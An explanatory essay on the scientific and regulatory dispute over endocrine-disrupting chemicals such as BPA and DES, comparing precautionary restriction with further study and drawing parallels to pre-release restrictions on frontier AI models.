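# Restrict now or study further: the endocrine disruptor dispute and what it implies for AI releases

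## The choice between restricting now and studying further

Regulators often have to decide about a product before anyone can show whether it does harm. Early studies give grounds for worry, but better studies will take years, and people keep using the product in the meantime. If regulators wait, many people may be harmed during the delay, but restricting the product at once may remove something useful and harmless or push manufacturers towards a less tested substitute. Further research makes both mistakes less likely, but regulators still have to decide whether to allow the product while that research continues.

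Chemicals that interfere with hormones have posed this problem for more than thirty years. The Endocrine Society (2025), an international association of hormone researchers and physicians, wants regulators to take precautions where conclusive data on human safety are missing, while other scientists and some regulators want firmer proof of harm first. Developers of the most capable AI models and the governments that oversee them now face a similar decision when a new model is ready for release.

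### Hormones and the chemicals that disturb them

Hormones are chemical messengers that the thyroid, ovaries, testes and other glands release into the blood, which carries them to cells with a matching receptor. Growth and reproduction depend on these signals. Hormones work at concentrations of parts per billion, so a small change in the amount can have a large effect. Before birth, hormones direct how organs form, and a disturbance at that stage may leave permanent changes that the same dose would not cause in an adult.

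An endocrine-disrupting chemical (EDC) is a chemical or mixture from outside the body that can interfere with hormone action. Some EDCs mimic a hormone, some block its receptor, and others disturb the proteins and enzymes that transport hormones or break them down. EDCs are not limited to industrial products; NIEHS, the US government's institute for environmental health research, lists the plant compounds in soy foods among its common examples. Because the definition is based on what a chemical can do, calling a chemical an EDC doesn't establish that it has harmed anyone.

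Most homes contain two of the best-studied EDCs, bisphenol A (BPA) and phthalates. Manufacturers use BPA to make polycarbonate, a hard plastic, and epoxy resins, which line some food and drink cans. Phthalates are a large group of liquids that soften plastic. They are also found in products such as food packaging, children's toys, medical device tubing, nail polish, hair spray and shampoo. People can reduce their contact with such chemicals but, as NIEHS notes, cannot avoid it completely, which is one reason the question falls to regulators as well as shoppers.

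Nobody knows exactly how many chemicals are endocrine disruptors. NIEHS cites an Endocrine Society estimate that 1,000 or more of nearly 85,000 human-made chemicals could be. The Society's 2025 statement puts the number of chemicals on the market at about 350,000 and says the vast majority went on sale without any authority positively determining that they were safe.

The clearest human case is diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to women with high-risk pregnancies from the 1940s to the 1970s in the mistaken belief that it prevented miscarriage. By the early 1970s researchers had linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters. The harm became apparent only when the daughters grew up, after doctors had prescribed the drug for decades. DES shows that a substance that acts like a hormone can injure the next generation. It is weaker evidence that can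 linings cause harm, because the women took far larger doses than anyone gets from packaging.

An experiment that gave BPA to half of a large group of pregnant women and followed their children could in principle close that gap, but no ethics committee would allow it. The alternative is to follow people for many years and compare those with more and less exposure. The Endocrine Society points out that this is difficult and expensive, and takes even longer if the effects might pass to grandchildren. Regulators therefore rely mostly on cell and animal experiments and on observational studies, in which people with more exposure may differ from the rest in other ways.

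### Hazard, exposure and risk

Much of the argument over EDCs depends on the difference between hazard, exposure and risk, which people confuse in everyday speech. EUFIC's *Hazard vs. Risk* (2024), a leaflet from a European food information organisation, explains the terms using an egg. A hazard is something that can cause harm under some conditions, such as Salmonella bacteria in the egg. Exposure is how much of the hazard reaches people, when and for how long. Somebody who eats the egg raw may swallow live bacteria, while thorough cooking kills them. Risk is the chance and size of harm, given the hazard and the actual exposure. It is high for the raw egg and low for the cooked one, though both began with the same bacteria.

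The hazard of BPA is that it can interfere with hormone action. Exposure depends on how much BPA moves from the can lining into the food, how often a person eats canned food, and whether that person is pregnant, an infant or an adult of sixty. Scientists can agree on the hazard and still disagree about the risk, and much of the dispute is of this kind.

The distinction also applies to how rules are written. Hazard-based regulation restricts a thing because it can cause harm, while risk-based regulation restricts it only for the harm that officials expect at actual exposure. A strict hazard-based rule for eggs would keep any egg with detectable salmonella off the shelves, but a risk-based rule could take account of how people cook. The risk-based rule wastes fewer eggs, but officials must also know how much people take in and what that amount does to them. For EDCs, this knowledge is hard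 to get. A legislature's choice between the two kinds of rule therefore partly determines how much proof a restriction will need.

### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the standard statement of the precautionary principle, a name that covers a family of rules with the same core. Under Principle 15, states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

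The precautionary principle arose mostly from experience of acting too late. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Authorities disregarded the danger until a causal link with lung disease was proved, and by then it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

Principle 15 is weaker than its reputation suggests. It applies only to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, and states need act only "according to their capabilities". It covers the environment and doesn't mention human health, although later versions do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one reading in which the principle limits the arguments that can be made against a restriction. Under it, an official may still object that the threat is small or that the measure would cost too much, but not that unfinished science is by itself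 a reason to do nothing.

This is the weak form of the principle, which holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. It permits a regulator to act early but does not require it to. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and the best-known critic of precaution, accepts the weak form and calls it a "truism". That seems a little harsh, given how long regulators used missing proof as an excuse, but two people can accept Principle 15 and still disagree about whether to restrict any given chemical.

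The strong form goes further and requires the maker to show safety. Its usual source is the 1998 Wingspread Statement, the work of some 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists who met at the same Wisconsin conference centre where researchers had coined the term "endocrine disruptor" seven years earlier. According to Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, emerging toxic risks such as EDCs were its main target. Under the statement, officials should take precautionary measures when an activity threatens harm, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof. In Sachs's own version, regulation applies by presumption when a product poses a serious threat, even if scientists do not fully understand that threat, and the product's proponent bears the burden of overcoming the presumption.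 Sachs added the word "serious" because without it any trivial worry would trigger regulation.

The burden of proof determines which side must produce the evidence. Critics of precaution sometimes confuse it with the standard of proof, which determines how strong the evidence must be. A maker who bears the burden has to meet a threshold that a legislature can set high or low. The maker does not have to prove with certainty that nothing will ever go wrong, which nobody could do for any product.

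Both arrangements exist in American law. A company that wants to sell a new drug must first satisfy the Food and Drug Administration, which Sachs counts as strong precaution. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 took the opposite approach to industrial chemicals. When Sachs wrote, before Congress amended the act in 2016, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical, and the act did not require routine risk assessments. Requiring a company to demonstrate safety gives it a reason to run studies that it may prefer to avoid if its product counts as safe until somebody shows otherwise.

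Sunstein objects that the strong form is paralyzing, because restrictions carry risks of their own. A can without its lining, for example, may corrode and spoil the food. If every serious uncertain risk triggers a presumption against the activity that causes it, the principle forbids both the lining and its removal. Sachs replies that the presumption can be overcome, that the measure may be as mild as a warning label, and that a law could let the maker overcome the presumption by showing that the benefits exceed the costs. This answers the charge of paralysis, but it relies on a threshold of seriousness, a standard of proof and a choice of measure. The principle contains none of these, and Sachs accepts that legislation has to supply them.

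The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found no universally accepted definition of the precautionary principle, but reported that most experts do not interpret it in the strong form, as calling for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

### Frontier models and the evidence dilemma

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, programming, answering scientific questions and operating a computer. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A pre-deployment restriction is a limit on a model's release that a developer or a government sets before the model is released. It may withhold the model altogether, limit access to certain customers, or require the developer to monitor use and block dangerous requests. Much of the evidence for deciding whether to impose a restriction comes from capability evaluations,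 which test what a model can do.

Some companies have already restricted models on incomplete evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models would give such help. Restricting them because it had not been ruled out is close to the reasoning of the strong form. Unlike in drug approval, each company set its own test and judged its own result, and most commitments of this kind remain voluntary.

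Bengio and colleagues, guided by more than 100 experts, say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain new capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful. If they wait for conclusive evidence, society may stay exposed to serious harm.

Rules based on computing power show how restricting too early can go wrong. Some governments decide which models fall under risk-management requirements by the amount of computation used to train them. Since then, developers have made large gains by refining models after the initial training and by letting them compute for longer when answering a question, so a threshold on training alone may miss part of what makes a model capable. Legislation takes years to write and change, while the best systems improve noticeably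 from month to month.

Restricting too late is most serious with open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. No one can recall the copies, because they are on machines the developer doesn't control. Users can also remove the safeguards more easily. A regulator that finds the danger a year after release has few of the options it had before.

Testing AI models for longer would help less than one might hope. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in the world. Developers also hold much of the relevant information and keep some of it private. Finally, a developer may replace a model before a study of it comes out, whereas a slow study of BPA will still be relevant in twenty years because the molecule will be the same.

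The evidence dilemma is more even-handed than Principle 15, but less decisive. The Rio text concerns the mistake of acting too late, and guards against the opposite mistake only by asking that measures be cost-effective. Bengio and colleagues name both mistakes, do not say which is worse, and make no policy recommendations. Others apply the precautionary principle directly to AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate against human extinction by AI, even though scientists disagree about how probable it is. The argument depends on precaution being a general principle of law that applies well beyond the environment, and lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only a duty to do something about AI, and a government would still not know whether to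 hold back a particular model.

### The steps of the decision

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual stages of risk management: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, with monitoring and review throughout. A regulator can work through the decision about a suspect chemical or an untried model in a similar order.

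A regulator first judges what an effect in rats, or a model's score on a test, shows about people in ordinary life. It then needs a standard of proof. Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of criteria in the planning stage, before any analysis. This order makes sense because anyone who sets the standard after seeing the results can choose one that gives the answer they wanted. Next, the regulator compares the harm from waiting if the danger is real with the loss from a restriction if it isn't. It chooses a measure only after making this comparison. The options range from a label to a ban for a chemical, and from monitored access to no release for a model. The regulator also has to check what people will use instead. Finally, it decides when to review the case and what new finding would lead it to tighten or lift the restriction.

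## What the Endocrine Society recommends and what its critics reply

The dispute over EDCs has mostly been between endocrinologists, who study hormones and the diseases that hormone problems cause, and toxicologists, who study which doses of a substance do harm. Regulators base most chemical safety rules on toxicologists' methods. The Endocrine Society has set out the endocrinologists' case in a series of statements since 2009, and its best-known critics are editors of toxicology journals.

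### The Society's position from 2009 to 2025

The Society set up a task force on EDCs in 2008 and published its first Scientific Statement, *Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals*, a year later. In it, Diamanti-Kandarakis, Bourguignon and colleagues (2009) said there was strong evidence of reproductive harm, such as infertility and malformations, and "mounting evidence" of effects on the thyroid, body weight and blood sugar. They were more guarded about diabetes. Low doses of BPA disturbed the pancreas in animals and isolated cells, but apart from some epidemiological studies, nobody had established a direct link in people.

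In section X, they begin their recommendations from this gap and admit that direct causal links between EDCs and human disease are "difficult to draw". A study of more than 1,400 American adults had found that people with more BPA in their urine were more likely to have cardiovascular disease. But it measured both at the same time, so it couldn't show which came first. To study exposure before birth, researchers would have to measure it several times during pregnancy and then wait for the outcome, in some cases for 50 years or more.

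As early as 2009, the Society's task force was asking for both restriction and research. It wrote that, without direct information about cause and effect, the precautionary principle is "critical to enhancing reproductive and endocrine health", and it suggested that the Society lobby for regulation to reduce people's exposure. It also wanted more animal research, better measurement of the chemicals in people's bodies and more work on mixtures, which it described as very understudied.

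The Endocrine Society trusted animal studies because of the drug DES. Mice exposed to DES before birth developed breast cancer, and 25 years later researchers began to report more breast cancer among the daughters of women who had taken it. This is a good reason to take animal results seriously, but a single case doesn't show how often such results fail to apply to humans.

The Society went further in its 2012 Statement of Principles. The statement's lead author, the biologist R. Thomas Zoeller, had served on the 2009 task force. Endocrine News, the Society's magazine, reported a "streamlined" definition of an endocrine disruptor, which requires only that a chemical interfere with hormone action. The World Health Organization's 2002 definition also requires the chemical to cause an adverse effect in an intact organism, its offspring or a population.

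Another of the 2012 principles covers cases where harm has not been shown. It holds that chemicals that interfere with hormone action "should be presumed to produce adverse effects" (quoted in The Dake Page, 2012, a blog). Once a laboratory has shown interference, the burden of proof falls on anyone who thinks the chemical is harmless. This resembles the presumption that Sachs defends as strong precaution, except that Sachs's applies only when there is a serious threat.

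The Society addressed these principles mainly to the US Environmental Protection Agency. *The Endocrine Society Issues Statement of Principles* (Schmidt, 2012) describes the agency's two-stage screening programme, which first looks for chemicals that could interact with the hormone system and then examines how their effects vary with dose. Under the Society's presumption, a chemical that interferes with hormones would count as harmful before the second stage. According to CRE's *Endocrine Society Asks EPA to Adopt New Principles for Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals*, the Society also wanted the tests to include modern molecular methods and wanted active researchers to help weigh the results.

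In 2015 the Society published a second Scientific Statement, a review of more than 1,300 articles. *Executive Summary to EDC-2* (Gore, Chappell and colleagues, 2015) said there was now "far more conclusive evidence" about how EDCs disturb hormone systems, including in humans, and that it was therefore "more necessary than ever to minimize further exposures". The Society was now giving the evidence as its reason to cut exposure, whereas in 2009 it had recommended precaution because direct evidence was missing.

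The same summary still admits that causality is "difficult to prove" in a species that lives as long as ours, and that the studies linking EDCs to women's reproductive problems are somewhat inconsistent. On obesity and diabetes, Gore and colleagues concluded that there was enough evidence to say that some EDCs promote each condition, but later wrote that the human studies could not yet support a causal inference, because many measured people at only one point in time and diet could explain the results. The two passages are consistent only if the first is about animals, which a hurried reader could easily miss. The campaign group HEAL (2015) announced on the day of publication that, according to the Society, there was "no longer any doubt" that EDCs contribute to serious illnesses including obesity, diabetes and cancer. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, replied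 the same day. Food Packaging Forum's *Endocrine Society 2nd scientific statement on EDCs* lists its response, headed with the charge that the Society "disregards state of science", and reports that the Council urged the Society to adopt the industry's own principles for identifying EDCs.

The Endocrine Society's *Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals in the European Union* (2023) holds that the evidence already justifies regulating many EDCs, and that precaution should apply where the evidence is uncertain. It calls the demand for definitive proof of harm to humans "unachievable" for ethical reasons.

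The Endocrine Society used its firmest wording so far in its April 2025 position statement, where it wrote that research has "unequivocally established causality between EDC exposure and effects". An effect may be a change in a cell or a rat, and the Society later concedes that the contribution of EDCs to human disease is hard to measure unequivocally. It adds that judgements about causality still depend heavily on studies of animals and cells, whose results do not always carry over to people. The Society's scientific position has therefore changed less since 2009 than the statement's opening paragraph suggests.

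In 2009 the Endocrine Society supported precaution when evidence of harm was missing. By 2025 it held that precaution is "warranted in the absence of conclusive data of safety in humans", which shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to keep the chemical in use. Taken literally, this rule would cover almost every chemical on the market, because hardly any has conclusive data showing it is safe in humans.

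The 2025 statement also contains a narrower rule, that authorities "must" develop strategies to protect the public when peer-reviewed studies indicate a "strong possibility" of an adverse effect. This rule is easier to apply because it first requires evidence against the particular chemical. The 2009 task force had written only that the precautionary principle "should be used to inform decisions". The Society doesn't explain how its two rules fit together or what precaution would require for an unstudied chemical, but it does ask agencies to decide in advance how much evidence is enough to act.

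The tone changed partly because the documents are of different kinds. The 2009 and 2015 statements review research and add recommendations, whereas the 2025 text sets out what the Society wants governments to do. But the presumption of harm in 2012 and the demand for safety data in 2025 are substantive changes.

### The toxicologists' objections

The dispute became public in 2013, over a European law. The European Union regulates most chemicals according to risk, but its rules for pesticides and biocides (products that kill pests or microbes) are partly hazard-based. Identifying a chemical as an endocrine disruptor could therefore decide whether it stayed on the market. The rules gave the European Commission, the Union's executive, until December 2013 to settle how officials would identify endocrine disruptors.

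Eighteen editors of toxicology and pharmacology journals attacked the Commission's draft that summer in an editorial that several of the journals printed, *Scientifically unfounded precaution drives European Commission's recommendations on EDC regulation* (Dietrich, von Aulock and colleagues, 2013). They complained that the draft rested on a handful of publications without the necessary scientific robustness. They listed four, including the Society's 2012 Statement of Principles.

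The editors mainly argue that endocrine disruption is a mode of action, meaning a way a substance works on the body, and that it may or may not lead to harm. Hormones constantly respond to changes in the environment, which keeps the body in balance (homeostasis). A chemical that moves a hormone level within the normal range has had an effect, but the body may simply adjust. The editors see it as toxicologists' job to distinguish such adjustments from adverse effects.

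Dietrich and colleagues infer from this that EDCs have thresholds, doses below which they do no harm. If the body can compensate for small disturbances, only larger ones should harm it. They say experiments have proved such thresholds for many chemicals that do not damage DNA, including EDCs.

For the same reason, the critics distrust results from cells in a dish, which lack the body's means of correction. They would identify and regulate EDCs only by adverse effects relevant to whole animals or people and by potency, meaning how much of the chemical is needed to produce the effect. They also objected that the draft would treat animal data as relevant to humans unless other data showed otherwise. They argued that nobody could overturn this assumption, because nobody can demonstrate the absence of an effect.

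Some of the editors had already signed an open letter in June 2013 to Anne Glover, chief scientific adviser to the Commission's president. Dozens of other scientists also signed, many of them current or former members of European scientific committees. The signatories asked for a different kind of regulation, in which each substance would have a separate risk assessment based on its own toxicity tests and on people's exposure, as the European Food Safety Authority had recommended. Dietrich and colleagues themselves call concern about possible EDCs "sensible and important".

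### The endocrinologists' replies

Two groups answered within months. *Science and policy on endocrine disrupters must not be mixed* (Bergman, Andersson and colleagues, 2013) came from 41 researchers in the field. *Policy Decisions on Endocrine Disruptors Should Be Based on Science Across Disciplines* (Gore, Balthazart and colleagues) appeared in the Endocrine Society's journal in November 2013, signed by 48 journal editors and associate editors and 56 other scientists.

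Both groups object to treating hormones only as a system for keeping the body in balance. Bergman and colleagues point out that hormones also direct how the body forms. If a chemical blocks male hormones in a fetus, the resulting malformations are permanent, and there is no earlier balance to return to. Gore and colleagues call the evidence for such critical periods incontrovertible and trace it to a 1959 experiment on female guinea pigs that had received testosterone before birth. The editorial argues from compensation throughout and never mentions development, which is a serious omission.

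Bergman and colleagues apply the editors' own statistical point to thresholds. If no experiment can demonstrate the absence of an effect, none can demonstrate a threshold, which is a dose below which there is no effect. Even if fifty rats stay healthy at a low dose, that dose could still harm one animal in a thousand. Gore and colleagues checked the five references the editors cited for thresholds and report that they found the claim asserted there without supporting data. They add that people differ in age, health and genes and already carry other chemicals, so a population may have no single safe dose even if each person has one.

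These points refute the editors' claim to have proof, but they do not show that thresholds are absent, because an experiment that cannot detect a threshold cannot rule one out. Gore and colleagues also cite the precedent that regulators have long assumed no threshold for carcinogens that damage DNA. That assumption rests on the possibility that damage to a single cell is enough to start a tumour, and the editors were writing about chemicals that work in other ways. The precedent shows that a no-threshold rule is workable, but not that it suits hormones.

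The editors' complaint about cells in a dish seems to misdescribe the Commission's plans. Bergman and colleagues note that the editors cite no document for it. The latest public document, from an advisory group that included officials of 19 member states and an industry-funded scientific association, required an endocrine mode of action, an adverse effect and a plausible link between them. The sentence that the editors quote from the draft also requires "the demonstration of an adverse effect". Their complaint fits the Society's 2012 principles much better, because under those principles interference with a hormone is enough to create a presumption of harm.

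Bergman and colleagues reply that risk assessors, under an international framework, already assume that animal data are relevant to humans. A company can overturn this assumption by showing that the human body handles the chemical differently from the animal's, which does not require proving a negative. Without the assumption, there would be little sense in testing chemicals on animals. Oddly, the toxicologist Alan Boobis, first author of a paper setting out that framework, had signed the open letter to Glover.

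The last reply is about the editorial's title. Bergman and colleagues argue that precaution cannot be "scientifically unfounded" because it is a legal principle for dealing with scientific uncertainty, and politicians and lawyers decide how to apply it. They are right, but the same argument applies to endocrinologists. The Society's task force called precaution "critical" and recommended lobbying, and Bergman's group itself repeats an earlier conclusion that the state of the science "justified regulatory action". Scientists can estimate how likely a harm is, but they have no special authority on how likely it has to be before a government acts, which is a political decision.

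### The critique of the UNEP-WHO report

A parallel dispute concerned a report that the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and the World Health Organization (WHO) released in February 2013. Linda Birnbaum, then director of NIEHS, summed it up in *State of the Science of Endocrine Disruptors* (Birnbaum, 2013) as showing a "strong likelihood" that exposure in the womb or at puberty plays a role in reproductive problems, some cancers, obesity, diabetes and learning disorders. That summer, the toxicology editors put another of her articles on their list of weak sources.

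James Lamb and nine co-authors published the longest critique of the UNEP-WHO report in 2014. Four of them had already criticized a similar review for the European Union in *A critique of the European Commission Document* (Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2012), which objected to an "anecdotal approach" that fell short of a comprehensive assessment. Lamb's group likewise complained that the UNEP-WHO report had no systematic method for reviewing the literature and so could not count as a "state of the science". They also said it should have applied the criteria of Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who in 1965 listed nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal, such as its strength, its consistency across studies and whether the cause came before the effect.

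Several contributors to the UNEP-WHO report replied in *A path forward in the debate over health impacts* (Zoeller, Bergman and colleagues, 2014), arguing that Hill's criteria need adapting for EDCs. Hill's examples compared smokers with non-smokers, but no group of people is free of EDCs. Researchers could connect the DES cancers to a drug taken some 20 years earlier only because doctors had recorded the prescriptions. Hill himself had written that none of his nine criteria was indispensable, and that the evidence needed to act depends on what happens if the action is a mistake.

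Zoeller and colleagues are less convincing about the meaning of "cause". Lamb's group wrote that an agent causes an adverse effect if it leads to changes that would not have occurred without it. Zoeller and colleagues object that this might exclude smoking as a cause of lung cancer, because some lung cancers have other causes. But under this definition smoking still caused the cancers that would not have occurred without it, whatever caused the others. The difficulty is that nobody can tell whether smoking caused a particular patient's cancer, so researchers have to compare groups, and with EDCs the groups are hard to find.

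The critics had a point about method. Zoeller and colleagues agree that reviewers need transparent and unbiased rules. But they reply that existing methods handle only one chemical and one disease at a time, so reviewing the whole field would take hundreds of separate reviews, and they expect that broad assessments will always depend on experts' judgement. Eleven years later, the Endocrine Society asked regulators to use systematic reviews and dismissed approaches based on "expert judgement" as out of date. The Society now holds regulators to much the same standard that Lamb's group had applied to the UNEP-WHO report.

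### Conflicts of interest

Each side has connections that the other could criticize. In the 2009 statement by Diamanti-Kandarakis and colleagues, Ana Soto disclosed consulting for a law firm, and Zoeller disclosed work as an expert witness in federal court. They did not name the cases, and the other six authors had nothing to declare. Bergman and colleagues declared no competing interests, but added that the Commission, UNEP and WHO had invited several of them to write recent reports on the subject. Those authors were therefore partly defending their own work, as was Zoeller's group in 2014.

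Most of the accusations about conflicts of interest are made against the critics. Zoeller and colleagues cite a 2013 report by Stéphane Horel and Brian Bienkowski, published by the news site Environmental Health News under the headline that scientists critical of EU chemical policy "have industry ties". The editorial by Dietrich and colleagues names the signatories' journals but includes no statement of their interests. Zoeller and colleagues also point out that in 2007 Lamb and a co-author wrote a 14-page review of endocrine disruption for the Weinberg Group, a consultancy, and that it cited 21 references and did not use the systematic method they later demanded of others. Rhomberg and colleagues wrote the 2012 critique; two of them worked for the consultancy Gradient and another for a private toxicology company. In 2025 the Endocrine Society said that opposition to an international resolution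 welcoming the UNEP-WHO report came from a small number of "industry-aligned groups", which it did not name.

An author's employer is a reason to check a paper's arguments, but it doesn't show who paid for the paper or that the paper is wrong. When checked, some arguments on each side hold up. Professional interests may matter as much as money. The Society asks for more research funding and for endocrinologists on every body that assesses EDCs, while the toxicologists were defending the concepts and tests of their discipline.

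The rules for grading studies raise a related problem. Zoeller and colleagues describe a common scoring system, devised by three industry toxicologists, that gives its top grade to studies that follow official test guidelines and record-keeping rules called Good Laboratory Practice. Careful records make a study easier to audit but do not make its tests more sensitive. Regulators who rely on such scores may set aside university research that looked for subtler hormonal effects.

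### The Berlin agreement

By the end of 2015 the dispute had helped to delay the law. The Commission missed its deadline, Sweden took it to court, and the General Court of the European Union ruled that scientists' criticism of the draft did not excuse the delay. In April 2016 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment brought 23 scientists to Berlin for two days, including Dietrich and Boobis from one side of the dispute and Bergman and Zoeller from the other. *Scientific principles for the identification of endocrine-disrupting chemicals* (Solecki, Kortenkamp and colleagues, 2016) reports what they agreed.

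They made progress by separating hazard from risk. They decided that identifying an endocrine disruptor is a question of hazard and doesn't require knowing whether the chemical has a threshold. Thresholds matter later, when a regulator estimates the risk at a given dose.

The toxicologists secured the important condition that endocrine activity alone should not lead regulators to identify a chemical as an endocrine disruptor. The group used the WHO definition, which requires an adverse effect. The endocrinologists secured agreement that regulators should not consider potency when identifying a disruptor, but should consider it when they go on to characterize the hazard. The group also accepted that evidence of harm could come from a validated alternative test as well as from an intact animal, which softens the editors' 2013 position.

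All the participants accepted that interference with hormones during development can cause harm that appears only later in life, and that scientists know enough about it "to warrant regulatory action". Solecki and colleagues write that the remaining uncertainties "should not delay current efforts to regulate". This is a considerable concession from a group that included the first author of the 2013 editorial. The participants did not expect to agree soon on thresholds or on responses that change direction with dose. They thought that dose-response experiments alone could not settle the question of thresholds, and that researchers would also need to understand how the harm arises.

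The European Union adopted criteria for pesticides and biocides in 2017. In 2025 the Endocrine Society cited the Berlin agreement as support for leaving potency out of identification, which is fair. Its claim that the agreement also affirms its own definition of an EDC is hard to defend, because that definition requires only interference with hormone action, and the Berlin group said that endocrine activity is not enough to make a substance an EDC.

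### Science, policy and the chemicals in between

After Berlin, the main scientific disagreements are over whether harm during development has a threshold, what unusual dose responses mean for testing, and how much EDCs contribute to human disease. Research can narrow all three, although Zoeller and colleagues consider the argument over thresholds unproductive because available methods can't prove or disprove that they exist.

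Regulators have to assume something in the meantime, and what they should assume is a policy question that experiments can't settle. The toxicologists would work out a safe dose for each substance from its potency and people's exposure. The Endocrine Society favours hazard-based rules, under which a chemical's properties are a reason to reduce exposure even when no one can say what dose is safe. The first approach leaves people exposed if there is no threshold, and the second may restrict chemicals that do no harm at the doses people encounter.

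They also differ over costs. The editors warned that the draft would affect the economy, whereas the Endocrine Society doesn't want regulation to be based on the economic impact on manufacturers. That impact is a narrower concern than the cost-effectiveness the Rio Declaration calls for. The Society does count costs to patients, and cites a published estimate of the cost of inaction.

The dispute is more complicated than a choice between removing chemicals and studying them. The Endocrine Society attached a long list of research needs to its 2023 statement and supported sorting EDCs into several categories by strength of evidence. Its 2025 recommendations include public information and help for consumers in finding safer alternatives, which are much milder measures than a ban. The toxicologists would accept evidence of harm from properly conducted animal studies, along with data on potency,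 and did not ask regulators to wait for proof in humans.

The two positions differ most clearly on a chemical that interferes with hormones in the laboratory but has not yet been shown to harm a whole animal. The Society's 2012 principles say regulators should presume that it does harm, but under the Berlin agreement they could not yet call it an endocrine disruptor. The European Union's member states agreed unanimously in 2017 that BPA is an endocrine disruptor, so the argument over BPA is now about what dose harms people.

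## Judging a chemical when effects at real doses are hard to prove

Researchers cannot ethically run the experiment that would show what dose of BPA harms people, and every substitute leaves gaps. Regulators have filled those gaps with different assumptions and set very different limits. The German Senate Commission on Food Safety found in *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* that official limits for BPA differ by a factor of 250,000, a considerable part of the range between the most and the least toxic substances known.

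### Why proof in people takes decades

Cancer, infertility and metabolic disease may appear only decades after a chemical disturbs development in the womb or at puberty (Bega, 2026, *Hormone-disrupting chemicals linked to growing range of health harms, UN report finds*).

*Hormone-disrupting chemical mixtures linked to excess childhood weight* (Ferdinand, 2026), an article from the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes a study that illustrates how slowly evidence on these chemicals accumulates. Researchers followed 1,301 European mothers and their children. They found that exposure before birth to PFAS (a family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals) and to chemical mixtures was associated with a higher body mass index and more body fat up to the age of 15. Establishing an association with weight therefore took more than fifteen years, and the children are still too young for most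 of the diseases that worry endocrinologists.

The timing of exposure matters as well as the amount, so researchers need to know how much of a chemical reached the fetus in the few weeks when an organ was forming. This is hard to estimate for BPA because the body clears most of it within about a day, and a urine sample reflects little more than the woman's most recent meals. The resulting random errors usually make a real link look weaker than it is. A study that relies on one urine sample and finds no link with a child's health is therefore only weak evidence of safety.

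People also take in many EDCs at once. Suppose ten chemicals block the same receptor, and each is present at a tenth of the dose that would have an effect alone. Together they may act like one full dose, although each would pass a test by itself. The Endocrine Society objects that regulators still base safety levels on studies of single chemicals. Testing every combination instead seems impractical, since 1,000 EDCs would form nearly half a million pairs, not counting larger combinations or different doses. Studies of the mixtures people really carry avoid this problem, but they make it difficult to tell which chemical to restrict.

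Researchers also have no unexposed group for comparison. About 93 per cent of Americans aged six and over have detectable BPA in their urine, according to *Advancing human health risk assessment*. Muser Press' *Scientists warn of growing health threats of chemicals found everywhere* (2026), an AFP story, describes a study in which plastic waste and recycling workers in Thailand and Kenya wore silicone wristbands that absorb chemicals. Their wristbands picked up more than 20 hazardous chemicals, but those of the office workers used as controls picked up at least 11. Researchers can still compare people with more and less exposure, but if everyone smoked between fifteen and twenty cigarettes a day, comparing heavier and lighter smokers would show only a small part of what smoking does.

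Ethics committees do allow some experiments on people, though a long trial on pregnant women is out of the question. Researchers have given adult volunteers BPA to see how the body absorbs it and breaks it down, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) used two such studies in its latest assessment.

### What DES proved

Doctors could show that DES causes cancer in people because several of these obstacles were absent. In 1971 three physicians in Boston compared eight young women who had vaginal cancer with 32 others born at about the same time in the same hospitals. The mothers of seven of the eight had taken DES during the pregnancy, and none of the mothers of the other 32 had.

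Such a small study was convincing because this cancer is very rare in women so young, and because most mothers had never taken the drug, which provided a proper comparison group. Diabetes and low sperm counts are common and have many causes, so a chemical that added to them would be harder to notice.

The cancer affected only about one in a thousand women exposed to DES before birth. If every mother in the European study had taken DES, the researchers would probably have found one case or none.

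The DES doses limit what anyone can infer about BPA. Under a common regimen, women started on 5 milligrams of DES a day and reached 125 milligrams late in pregnancy. For a woman of 60 kilograms, this is about 80 to 2,000 micrograms per kilogram a day. Regulators in North America, Australia and Asia put dietary BPA intake at less than 0.5 micrograms per kilogram a day. DES is also a much more potent oestrogen than BPA, so the DES case doesn't show that a weaker oestrogen causes cancer at a dose hundreds or thousands of times smaller.

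The Endocrine Society also cites DES when it warns that current exposures may be harming future generations, but DES is weaker evidence of harm to generations after the women's own children. A female fetus contains the cells that will become her eggs, so a drug taken in pregnancy reaches the daughter and the cells that will produce the grandchildren. Researchers would have to find harm in the great-grandchildren to show that it had passed to people the drug never reached.

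### When a low dose does more than a high one

To set a safe dose, toxicologists usually give groups of animals several fairly high doses and look for the highest one that does no visible harm. They divide that dose by a safety factor, often 100, to allow for differences between animals and people and among people. They do not normally test the resulting dose, but assume that an effect absent at a high dose will also be absent at a lower one.

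This assumption fails if the chemical has a non-monotonic dose response, meaning that the effect changes direction as the dose rises. The following results are invented.

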